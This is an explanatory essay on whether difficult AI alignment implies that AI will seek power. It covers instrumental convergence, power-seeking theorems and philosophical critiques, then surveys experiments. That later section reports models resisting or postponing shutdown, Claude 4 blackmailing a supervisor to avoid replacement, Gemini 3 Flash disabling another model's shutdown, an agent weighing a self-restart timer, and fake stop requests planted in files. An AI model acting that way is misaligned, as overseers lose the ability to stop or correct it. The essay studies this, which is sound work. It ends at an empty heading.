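# Accepting that AI alignment is hard while doubting that AI will seek power

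## Two separate claims: alignment is hard, and AI will tend to seek power

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people it serves or affects want. Researchers who warn that advanced AI could end in catastrophe often claim both that alignment is hard to achieve and that capable AI systems will tend to seek power whatever their goals, because power helps with almost any goal. The best-known argument for catastrophe uses both claims. But some researchers accept that alignment is hard and doubt that AI will seek power, or describe ways AI could go badly wrong without any system seeking power.

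### Where the difficulty of alignment comes from

Schools had a version of this problem long before AI. Parents want their children to learn, but nobody can measure learning directly, so the authorities give teachers a measurable target, the average score on a standardized test. Teachers who aim at the score drill their pupils on test questions. Scores go up, but the pupils may learn less of whatever the test leaves out. Setting the target is called specification, which means stating what a person or system should do in a form that can guide instruction or training. The test score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, and it matched learning well enough until teachers had a reason to focus on the score alone.

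Carlsmith (2021), in the Open Philanthropy report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives this example alongside several from AI. In one, developers wanted a system to finish a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course, but it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training or test measure without doing the intended task. Carlsmith concedes that such faults are usually easy to fix in weak systems, but he worries about strong ones. People want capable AI because it finds solutions they would not have thought of, and for the same reason they cannot foresee which solutions will score well without achieving what they wanted.

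A perfect specification might not be enough either. Suppose that developers want a system to reach the exit of a maze and reward it for exactly that, but a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The system may learn to look for green arrows. If it does, it will go to the arrow even in a maze where the arrow is not at the exit.

Both systems are competent. Carlsmith uses "misaligned" only for unintended behaviour that comes from a system's objectives, so a trading program that tries to make money but misjudges a share price has failed without being misaligned. But neither the boat example nor the maze example involves an attempt to gain control. Further premises are needed to conclude that failures like these would lead to the end of human control.

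### The standard argument for catastrophe

In outline the argument has four steps:

1. People build highly capable AI agents, that is, systems that make plans and carry them out.
2. Some of these agents are misaligned.
3. Misaligned agents seek power over people.
4. They succeed, people lose control for good, and the loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's version has six premises, all of them about the period up to 2070. He splits the building step in two (such agents become feasible; people have strong incentives to build them) and treats the loss of control and its badness as separate premises. His agents have to meet a high bar. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and their picture of the world includes what they could do with power over people. Each premise gets a probability on the assumption that the earlier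 ones hold. In the four-step form:

P(catastrophe by this route) = P(built) × P(some misaligned | built) × P(seek power | misaligned) × P(succeed | seek power)

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps in his argument and got about 5% in 2021, then raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Halving the probability of one step, with the others unchanged, halves the product. It doesn't change the chance of catastrophe by some other route, and Carlsmith says explicitly that there are other ways to worry about AI.

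His premise that alignment is difficult already includes power-seeking, so it is easy to confuse the two claims. He writes that it will be much harder to build capable agents that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build agents that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. A reader can be convinced by the examples of the boat and the maze and still reject this premise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his argument with misalignment and power-seeking as separate claims, which makes the point of disagreement easier to find.

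Separating the two claims also shows what a sceptic has to defend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that to deny that a takeover would be likely if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) were misaligned, she has to say that it is unlikely to seek excessive power. This seems slightly too strong, because she could also say that it would try and fail. Carlsmith himself thinks success is far from certain, since people may manage to contain a series of worsening failures and tighten the rules after each one. Still, most of the philosophical dispute has been about whether AI would seek power.

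### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The case for that step goes back to two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defines the orthogonality thesis as the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A very intelligent system could in principle have almost any final goal, including counting grains of sand. The thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a note that it implies nothing about how easy it would be to give a system a particular goal. Orthogonality therefore does not show that alignment is hard or that AI will be dangerous. It does remove one reason for expecting a sufficiently intelligent machine to become wise or kind automatically.

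Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same means. Bostrom's list of these means includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. On survival, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats a line from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

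Bostrom's standard example is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the version retold in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the system bears people no malice, but getting rid of them would serve its goal because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain matter that could become paperclips. A modest goal is not obviously safer. Bostrom also considers an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything else it cared about.

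That last condition is demanding, and Bostrom is open about it. His reasoning is strongest for a system with mature technology and no rivals, which can acquire more resources with little effort. An agent that needs great effort to acquire resources, or that faces equally strong competitors, may lose more than it gains by expanding.

### A weak version and a strong one

In defining convergence, Bostrom starts from the claim that certain means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and adds a third, that agents would pursue such means far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. He argues that only the third can support the argument for catastrophe.

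Instrumental convergence has a weak version, that power is useful for many goals, and a strong version, that most capable agents would try to disempower people. Hardly anyone disputes the weak version. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him with many of his aims. He still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Getting from the weak version to the strong one requires showing that AI agents will care so little about such things that they would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve their goals.

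Carlsmith replies to this kind of comparison that human restraint may depend more on circumstances than on character. Most people never try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort is huge and the odds are poor, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If a capable AI system could get power that easily, the modest behaviour of humans would be weak evidence about what it would do. He nevertheless calls convergence an empirical claim that could turn out false, and lists it among the parts of his argument most likely to mislead. Training might, for instance, instil habits of planning that steer away from power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives a less hopeful view, arguing that penalties for visible power-seeking could end up rewarding power-seeking that is harder to detect. Thorstad and some other philosophers think that no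 existing argument establishes the strong version.

Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep control over resources or people beyond what the assigned task requires, so a trading program that buys the shares it was told to buy is not seeking power. A convergent drive is a tendency to seek power that we would expect in most capable agents because of instrumental convergence. The strong version of the claim that AI will seek power is that this drive exists and extends to disempowering people.

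### The four combinations

Carlsmith describes an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns. Its designers want it to supply both, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. The example can be extended to cover all four ways of accepting or rejecting the two claims.

| | Capable agents tend to seek power | Capable agents have no such tendency |
|---|---|---|
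| **Alignment is hard** | The controller starves town B in storms. It also breaks into outside computers to plan its deliveries better, and it blocks engineers who try to take it offline. | The controller starves town B in storms, and the designers struggle to find out why. It makes no attempt to extend its control, and engineers can switch it off. |
| **Alignment is manageable** | Early versions break into outside computers. The designers notice, build reliable limits into the objective, and the finished controller supplies both towns within them. | The controller supplies both towns as instructed. Early versions made mistakes, which the designers corrected, and none of them reached for more control. |

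The top row is close to Carlsmith's own text. He says the controller that merely starves town B may do serious harm but poses no threat to the entire future. He also allows for a version that plans strategically on behalf of town A and never considers plans that involve seizing power, although he suspects that training such a system would be delicate.

Authors do not always fit neatly into one box. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited form of convergence and says it is unclear whether alignment will prove hard, which puts him near the bottom left. Thorstad is on the right-hand side, but how high up is debatable. He expects some misalignment, which could be as minor as a system valuing green tea slightly too much, and doubts that it will be drastic.

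The four imaginable controllers show that the two claims can be true or false in any combination, but evidence for one may still bear on the other. Carlsmith expects that if designers find it easy to build systems with no use for illicit power, they will find it easy to get objectives right in general. Thorstad points out that people often argue that alignment is hard because useful goals for which power has no value are hard to find. Someone who doubts that AI will seek power can't use that argument, and has to argue instead from proxies, as with the boat, and from systems that learn the wrong lesson from their training, as with the maze.

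### Denying the drive, doubting it, and doing without it

Authors may have different reasons for not relying on a convergent drive. They may deny it, claiming that most capable agents will not have it, or doubt it, claiming that the arguments so far fail to establish it. They may also explain failure in a way that does not depend on whether the drive exists.

Someone who denies that AI will tend to seek power needs a positive reason to think it won't. Carlsmith discusses one that he associates with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, among others: humans seek power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and AI systems will not share that history. He answers that the convergence argument starts from the usefulness of power and does not appeal to human nature. Someone who only doubts the claim needs just to find the case for it inadequate, and could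 later accept a better argument without contradicting anything she had said. Tarsney reads Thorstad and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow as doubters who find that the claim lacks support but do not claim to have refuted it.

Someone can argue that AI is dangerous without relying on the claim that it will seek power, whatever they think of that claim. Kasirzadeh describes how many smaller AI harms might add up to a collapse, without ruling out a sudden takeover. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that countries racing to build advanced AI will skimp on safety. That pressure exists whatever goals AI systems turn out to have. But they also warn that a superintelligence might escape human control and become the dominant power itself, and Thorstad cites earlier work by Dung as a version of the power-seeking argument.

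If an author explains how AI could cause harm without mentioning a drive to seek power, the omission is not evidence that she denies or doubts the drive, just as an engineer who explains how rust could bring down a bridge has expressed no view about floods. The author may leave the drive out because the systems she studies are not agents, because she wants to persuade readers who reject it, or because someone else has covered it. To find out whether she denies or doubts the drive, readers have to look at what she says about it.

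### Existential catastrophe without extinction

In many accounts where AI has no drive to seek power, people end up alive but no longer in charge. This can still be an existential catastrophe, which is usually defined as human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Permanent loss of control is one form of that loss. For example, AI systems might run the economy and the state while everyone is fed and housed, but no later generation could ever regain control. Nobody would have died, but the range of futures open to humanity would have shrunk drastically. A loss of control that people reversed after ten years would not qualify, however bad those years were.

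Carlsmith admits that one can dispute this, since a future controlled by AI systems might be good, and sharing power with them may even turn out to be right. He objects to a handover that people never chose. Carlsmith and Kasirzadeh both draw on the definition of existential catastrophe given by the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks of it as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh drops that condition, so a loss of control that builds up over decades counts just as a sudden one does.

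## Why some philosophers doubt a general tendency to seek power

The case for a convergent drive to seek power rests on the idea that people can often guess an agent's means without knowing its ends. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online introduction to the idea, asks readers to imagine landing on a distant planet and finding giant metal pipes and high-voltage cables. They would guess that someone had built the structure for a purpose, even without knowing what the purpose was, because many kinds of manufacturing need pipes and electricity. Defenders of convergence similarly argue that we can expect an AI to seek power without knowing its goals, because power is useful for many of them. Researchers have tried to prove a version of this mathematically, but some philosophers doubt that either the proofs or the informal arguments show that AI would try to disempower people.

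### The power-seeking theorems

The best-known proofs of a tendency to seek power are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). They use a Markov decision process, a simple model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. An optimal policy collects the most reward possible over time, where a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

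Power, on their definition, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each reward function represents a possible goal, so the power of a state is roughly the reward an agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent does not control where it starts. The factor at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

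Suppose that a system can either let people shut it down, which leaves it in one end state, or stay on and then choose among three other end states. It chooses based only on the reward of the state where it ends up. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The state from which the system chooses among the other three has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

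The result holds without random draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and staying on is best in the other 18. The theorems generalise this. Roughly, if the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

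Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man. If the rules stayed the same but arbitrary rewards replaced the scoring, most reward functions would still make it best for the player not to run straight into a ghost, because a dead player is stuck in one final state while a living one can reach thousands of others. But more power isn't always better, even in the model. An appendix gives an example where the action leading to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the others it is a detour.

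### From the theorems to real systems

Developers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than choosing one at random, which makes some arrangements of rewards much more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that developers may still find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This is plausible, but the theorems do not prove it.

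A trained system can also end up aiming at something other than what its reward function rewards, as in the maze example. Turner has since argued, similarly, that trained policies do not optimise reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends the view that power-seeking is a real tendency, reports this argument and accepts that the caution applies to Turner's own theorems.

Defenders have tried to close this gap. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli also proved that a broad class of decision-makers tends to move towards states with more options, provided that someone could redirect them towards many different goals. This work answers the complaint that real systems are never optimal, but it still relies on counting the goals a system could have and does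 not show which of them training will produce.

An agent can also keep its options open without taking control from people. In the example with four end states, staying on need not harm anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the distant future would accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power in their sense would disempower other agents, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

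### Thorstad on misalignment

Thorstad doubts the drive without claiming to have disproved it, and looks for an argument that supports the strong version of convergence.

One common argument is that people will deploy many misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad objects that the two premises need different kinds of misalignment. The first is plausible if "misaligned" covers any undesirable goal, but that includes harmless flaws, such as liking green tea slightly too much. The second is plausible only if agents are drastically misaligned, for example because they give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value some other goal so highly that achieving it would outweigh that harm.

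Defenders point to failures like those of the boat and the maze. Another agent, rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible, put a bucket over its head. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to test treatments. Thorstad accepts that such faults will occur and that some will go undetected. But he notes that many of the real examples involve very simple systems, and argues that a system trained on most of human knowledge would be less likely to misread an instruction so badly. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

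The test supports part of Thorstad's case. Language models can understand what people mean by an instruction, so Russell's scenario is less likely to result from a misreading. But the test is weak evidence about what a superintelligent system would do. A system can know that people would object to an action without caring that they would, which is why Bostrom separated intelligence from goals. Thorstad also observes that a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to tell them. A dangerous system could therefore give the same answer to his question as a safe one.

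### Thorstad on the theorems

Thorstad's first objection to the theorems of Turner and colleagues is that they support the wrong claim. The theorems suggest that agents will avoid shutdown, but they do not show that agents will do anything catastrophic. Avoiding shutdown matters if an agent is already doing something catastrophic, but an agent that puts itself in a good position to achieve its goals might have the goal of benefiting humanity or saving whales. Thorstad also notes that Turner and colleagues give little argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to grabbing resources.

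The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a theorem about resistance to shutdown that doesn't rely on counting reward functions. It shows that, under six assumptions about how an agent's preferences and planning work, the agent will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what would happen with the button pressed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that one of the assumptions is that the agent has no objection to tampering with the button in itself. He also argues that the usefulness of survival for one goal doesn't settle what an agent with many goals would do, because it may also care about respecting people's wishes, and a catastrophe might badly set back many of its other goals.

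In his second objection, Thorstad imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the small example above, replacing the shutdown state with ten such states would make entering Dreamland best in ten cases out of 13. If counting reward functions predicts behaviour, designers could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. Thorstad has some sympathy for the obvious reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike. But then we can't predict what the agent will do by counting states, and shutdown looked unattractive only because of that counting.

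A defender of the theorems could answer that we should count only the states that matter to the agent, and that an active agent can probably reach more of these than one that is switched off. This seems right for many goals. But it assumes something about what the agent cares about, and the theorems were appealing because they seemed to need almost no such assumptions.

The third objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the agent. Thorstad imagines he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He values helping at 1 and the crimes at −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the four actions, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice, the same three quarters that favoured staying on. But it isn't just luck that he helps her, and adding more possible crimes would not make him more dangerous. Thorstad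 thinks a superintelligent system could likewise learn, from imperfect training, that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

The comparison shows that counting possible values does not tell us how likely each one is. But it assumes that training an AI system works at least roughly as well as a decent upbringing, and anyone who thinks alignment is hard will question this.

### Gallow on random desires

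Gallow grants more to the defenders in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He supposes that we know nothing about the desires of a superintelligent agent called Sia, so he treats them as a random draw from all possible desires and asks what she would probably do if she were rational.

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful for an agent to have from what the agent would pursue, since pursuing something has drawbacks and may fail. Carlsmith's example of the billion-dollar cheque suggests a reply: a superintelligence might be able to gain power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that Sia would face few of them already assumes something about her desires. If her only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her.

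He proves that in a single choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either, even if one action gains resources and the other doesn't. But a single choice leaves out the main reason to want power, which is to use it later. With more options, or several choices in a row, he finds that Sia's choices are biased in three ways.

She is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action with one certain result may be very good or very bad by her standards, while the good and bad results of an uncertain action tend to average out, so actions with certain results are her best option more often. The effect can be small. In one example with three actions, her probabilities of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%.

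Sia also leans towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose she can take one prize today or wait for a different prize tomorrow, and so on for 100 days. The first prize is unlikely to be the one she wants most, so she will probably wait. This is close to the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a tendency to survive. In his example, Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she lives. All else equal, the extra choices make her more likely to play. The example is rather artificial, since staying safe in real life usually leaves an agent with many choices. But it shows that the option with more possible choices isn't always the one more likely to keep an agent alive.

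The third tendency is to keep her present desires, because a future self with different desires may choose things that she doesn't now want. Even this is controversial. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because dropping a goal is not a failure to pursue a goal the agent still has. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a defender of convergence replied that people will probably build AI that protects its values anyway, since humans roughly do this, current systems seem to do it a bit, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. On this view even slightly wrong values could make a powerful system dangerous, which also answers Thorstad's point about green tea. But the defender is arguing from what developers are likely to build, and so gives up the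 claim that rationality alone would produce the drive.

Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false" but contains some truth. He finds no general tendency to seek resources, better technology or survival, and doubts that the three tendencies he does find make human extinction likely. Getting rid of people might leave Sia, his hypothetical AI, with fewer choices, because other agents keep creating new decisions for her. An action can also be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion favour round numbers, but hardly any will pick exactly 500 million.

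### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney thinks the critics have missed something. He describes an agent's position by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. An agent that can set the chance of rain anywhere from 20% to 80% has more power over the weather than one that can only set it between 40% and 60%. He then asks what an agent would choose if its goals were random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

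If one position allows everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely, but not certain, to choose it. If it extends the agent's range in every direction, any agent with preferences about the outcomes will choose it. A general-purpose resource such as money might come close to doing this. He also proves a weaker result for some positions that give control over different outcomes, where a random agent is still more likely, but not certain, to choose the one with the wider range.

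Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, it is useful in the same trivial way as free birthday candles. Tarsney admits that his simplest results are elementary but thinks they matter. They imply that some agents would risk a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position. They also support the claim that survival is useful for most goals, since a surviving agent can usually get the same result as its destruction by doing nothing, and it has other options too.

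But real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, and many positions cannot be ranked by power. Tarsney proves this with a choice, shown here for three possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that is easy to please values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. The table shows the best expected value each agent can get in each position.

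| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to please** | 1 | 0.8 |
| **Hard to please** | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The first agent chooses A and the second chooses B. Convergence doesn't let us predict which position a random agent would choose, because that depends on which kind of agent is more common.

Instrumental convergence predicts much more when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects most agents of the kind he models to seek it, unless the attempt has serious drawbacks or they expect to do very well without it. If AI agents instead live in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things they want, convergence may be little help in predicting what they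 will do. Much of the disagreement is then about whether any AI system could get far enough ahead of its rivals to have a good chance of absolute power, which the theorems do not address.

Critics could object that AI might dislike seeking power. Tarsney replies that, if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power, so the tendency may survive. He accepts that an agent can gain power without taking it from others. If several friends share a pizza and each would accept whatever the others suggest, each has complete power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and refuse to give way, one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of another's. This partly answers the complaint that keeping options open is harmless, although he leaves it to others to work out when disempowering people would be useful for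 most goals.

### What the critics accept about alignment

None of the three philosophers argues that alignment is hard. Thorstad expects some misalignment, but his case against a drive to seek power depends partly on training going well enough to prevent drastic misalignment. Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument. He thinks it is a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. Tarsney is undecided about how hard alignment will be and does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

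Someone who thinks alignment is hard but doubts that AI will tend to seek power can use only some of these philosophers' arguments. She can agree that counting reward functions does not show how likely an AI is to seek power, and that an agent could keep its options open without disempowering anyone. But she cannot easily share Thorstad's confidence that a capable system will learn to put human control above its other goals, because she doubts that training can reliably teach a system what people want. If she still expects such systems not to seek power, she needs another reason, for instance that their mistakes will be too inconsistent to form a plan.

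## What experiments and incidents show about power-seeking in current systems

The arguments so far concern hypothetical agents whose goals a philosopher chose or drew at random. Since 2025 researchers have tested real language models, usually by giving a model a task and then threatening to switch it off or replace it. Avoiding shutdown is only a small step towards power, but it is the behaviour the power-seeking theorems come closest to predicting, and it is easy to set up in an experiment. A test is most informative about a convergent drive if the model resists because staying on helps it reach a goal, if nobody wrote the conflict into the prompt, and if the model still resists after clear instructions to stop.

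### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems to fetch one at a time with a command. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next use of the command would start a script that shut it down. As Thorstad recounts, Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. The three most capable models did so in 88% to 95% of runs.

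Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were simply confused, because the same user had told them to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown without saying which took priority. In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they built a similar test and varied the wording. In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran a maths test of this kind on a newer Chinese model. The Straits Times (*DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*) and Rzeczpospolita (*Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania*) both reported the results. The table shows how often each model resisted shutdown.

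| Model and tester | Warned of shutdown only | Told to allow shutdown | Told that shutdown comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** (Palisade) | 88–95% | 0% | |
| **o3** (Palisade) | 88–95% | 2% | |
| **Grok 4** (Palisade) | 88–95% | 72% | 2% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** (Google DeepMind) | 93% | 16% | 0% |
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** (Fangcun) | 39% | about 2.6% | |

The Gemini figures are not directly comparable with Palisade's because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as resistance, even when a model first tried to hand in its answers. But clearer instructions reduced resistance in every case. Grok 4's resistance was the hardest to reduce. An instruction to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task lowered the rate only to 67%, while an instruction giving shutdown priority over everything else lowered it to 2%.

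Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran two further checks. In one, they kept the clear instructions but told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. If Gemini had a drive to survive, it should have shown here, but Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. In the other, they went back to the unclear wording and asked for the shutdown only after Gemini had handed in its answers. Again it complied every time. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs of each check.

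Gemini's written reasoning supports the same interpretation. The possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle appeared in a third of the runs where Gemini resisted after a warning alone, and in 89% of the fewer runs where it resisted despite an instruction to comply.

The models in these tests did try to avoid shutdown as a means to a goal, but the goal and the conflict both came from the prompt, and better wording removed nearly all of the resistance. Palisade's researchers largely agree. They attribute the behaviour to something like a drive to finish tasks and say they never claimed that the models wanted to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their wording would work elsewhere. They found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than theirs, which suggests that small differences in phrasing matter more than a developer would like.

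Thorstad adds that no model in Palisade's test could have done significant harm by continuing, and that one study of one task is a weak basis for predicting a catastrophe. Fangcun's result partly answers the second objection, since a different group found resistance in a different company's model. But the ambiguity explanation also predicts this result.

### Whether it matters where the goal came from

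An online discussion of the re-analysis brought out a deeper disagreement. One of the researchers distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from finishing a task it was given. In the general kind, training has made the model tend to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The researcher thought that the narrow kind fully explained the results of the maths tests, and that the tests were therefore no evidence for the general kind.

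A critic replied that the argument for catastrophe needs only the narrow kind of power-seeking. If a model concludes in each new conversation that staying on and gaining resources would help with its current task, it will seek power in almost every task, even without a lasting goal of its own. The critic also doubted that instructions could contain this, because an order to allow shutdown covers only shutdown. A capable model might find many other unwelcome ways to complete its task, and developers can't list them all in advance.

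The researcher thought this point mattered most, because if a model takes its goals from the prompt, it can take its limits from there too. People could then tell it never to do anything its creators would disapprove of, which would make it much safer than a system whose goals training had fixed. But the researcher conceded that simply telling the model to follow the user's intent would probably not have worked in the maths test, because the model couldn't tell what the user intended. The critic seems right that convergence doesn't require a lasting goal. But the maths tests only show that a specific limit holds in a situation the researchers knew well, so it is still unclear whether a few general limits would hold in situations nobody had thought of.

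### Stopping agents during ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents respond to requests to stop in conditions closer to normal use. They took recordings of agents doing programming tasks, including sessions with real developers, and cut each one off at ten points. At each point they inserted a request to stop, such as a plain "Stop now, please" or a notice that an emergency elsewhere needed the computing resources. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. They ran 63,000 tests across seven models and six kinds of request.

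The agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one standard set of tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on the developer sessions. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the small open model Qwen 3.8 27B on one of the standard sets. Four of the seven models never went above 1.1%.

The signature made a large difference. In earlier runs without it, Qwen's rate on the same tasks was 47.5%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 had a rate of 23% instead of zero. Some of this apparent resistance may be sensible caution, because an agent that stops for anyone is easy to control but also easy for an outsider to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files that the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one, and Qwen obeyed none.

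In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures still came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. One model, Kimi K3, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a fix it had finished. It also received a warning that its budget was nearly used up, ending with an order to stop, and took this as a reason to work faster. Other failures look more like slips. In nearly a fifth of the failures in the developer sessions, the agent agreed to stop and then chose the option for postponing.

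On the standard tasks, most agents that failed to comply just kept working. An operator who can't reliably stop an agent has a real problem, but continuing to edit code is not an attempt to gain control. Every test interrupted a task that someone had assigned, so the results are little evidence of what the agents would do in pursuit of a goal of their own.

### Blackmail and the protection of other models

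The result of Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* is harder to attribute to unclear instructions. Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Using a secret to control a person's decision is much closer to power-seeking than disabling a script is.

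Anthropic also tested a version without the conflict over goals. The models had no explicit goal, and the emails said the replacement would share the current model's goals. Most models still resorted to blackmail. *AI self-preservation is probably due to instruction*, a forum commentary that otherwise favours the ambiguity explanation, notes that explicit safety warnings did not stop the behaviour either.

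This is the best experimental evidence for a motive beyond finishing an assigned task, but it is still hard to interpret. The scenario presented the models with both a threat and a ready way to avert it. Some models reasoned that they had served the company well and that losing them would harm it, some distrusted the description of the replacement, and some asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up.

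Later evidence is mixed. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers found that scheming almost disappeared when they left out language stressing the importance of the model's goal, and that businesses rarely use such language. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz also left it out, and still found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials if the two had worked well together before.

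Neither a drive to finish tasks nor standard instrumental convergence, which is about an AI keeping itself running, easily explains Gemini's behaviour towards the other model. Unless the other model's survival would help Gemini with some goal, the behaviour looks more like misplaced loyalty picked up in training.

Inc. Russia reports OpenAI's account of an incident in real use. A model working as a researcher's assistant read in the company's chat that an update might take it offline. It considered setting up a timer outside its own environment to restart itself, partly because the researcher valued an agent that was always available. It dropped the idea, left handover notes and told the researcher about the coming interruption. OpenAI's Marcus Williams did not consider this misalignment, though he thought such planning could make other incidents worse.

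Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the account. If it is accurate, the model found a convergent means without anyone staging a conflict, and then decided against using it. Thorstad and Gallow point to this gap between what would be useful to an agent and what the agent will do.

### The Hugging Face incident

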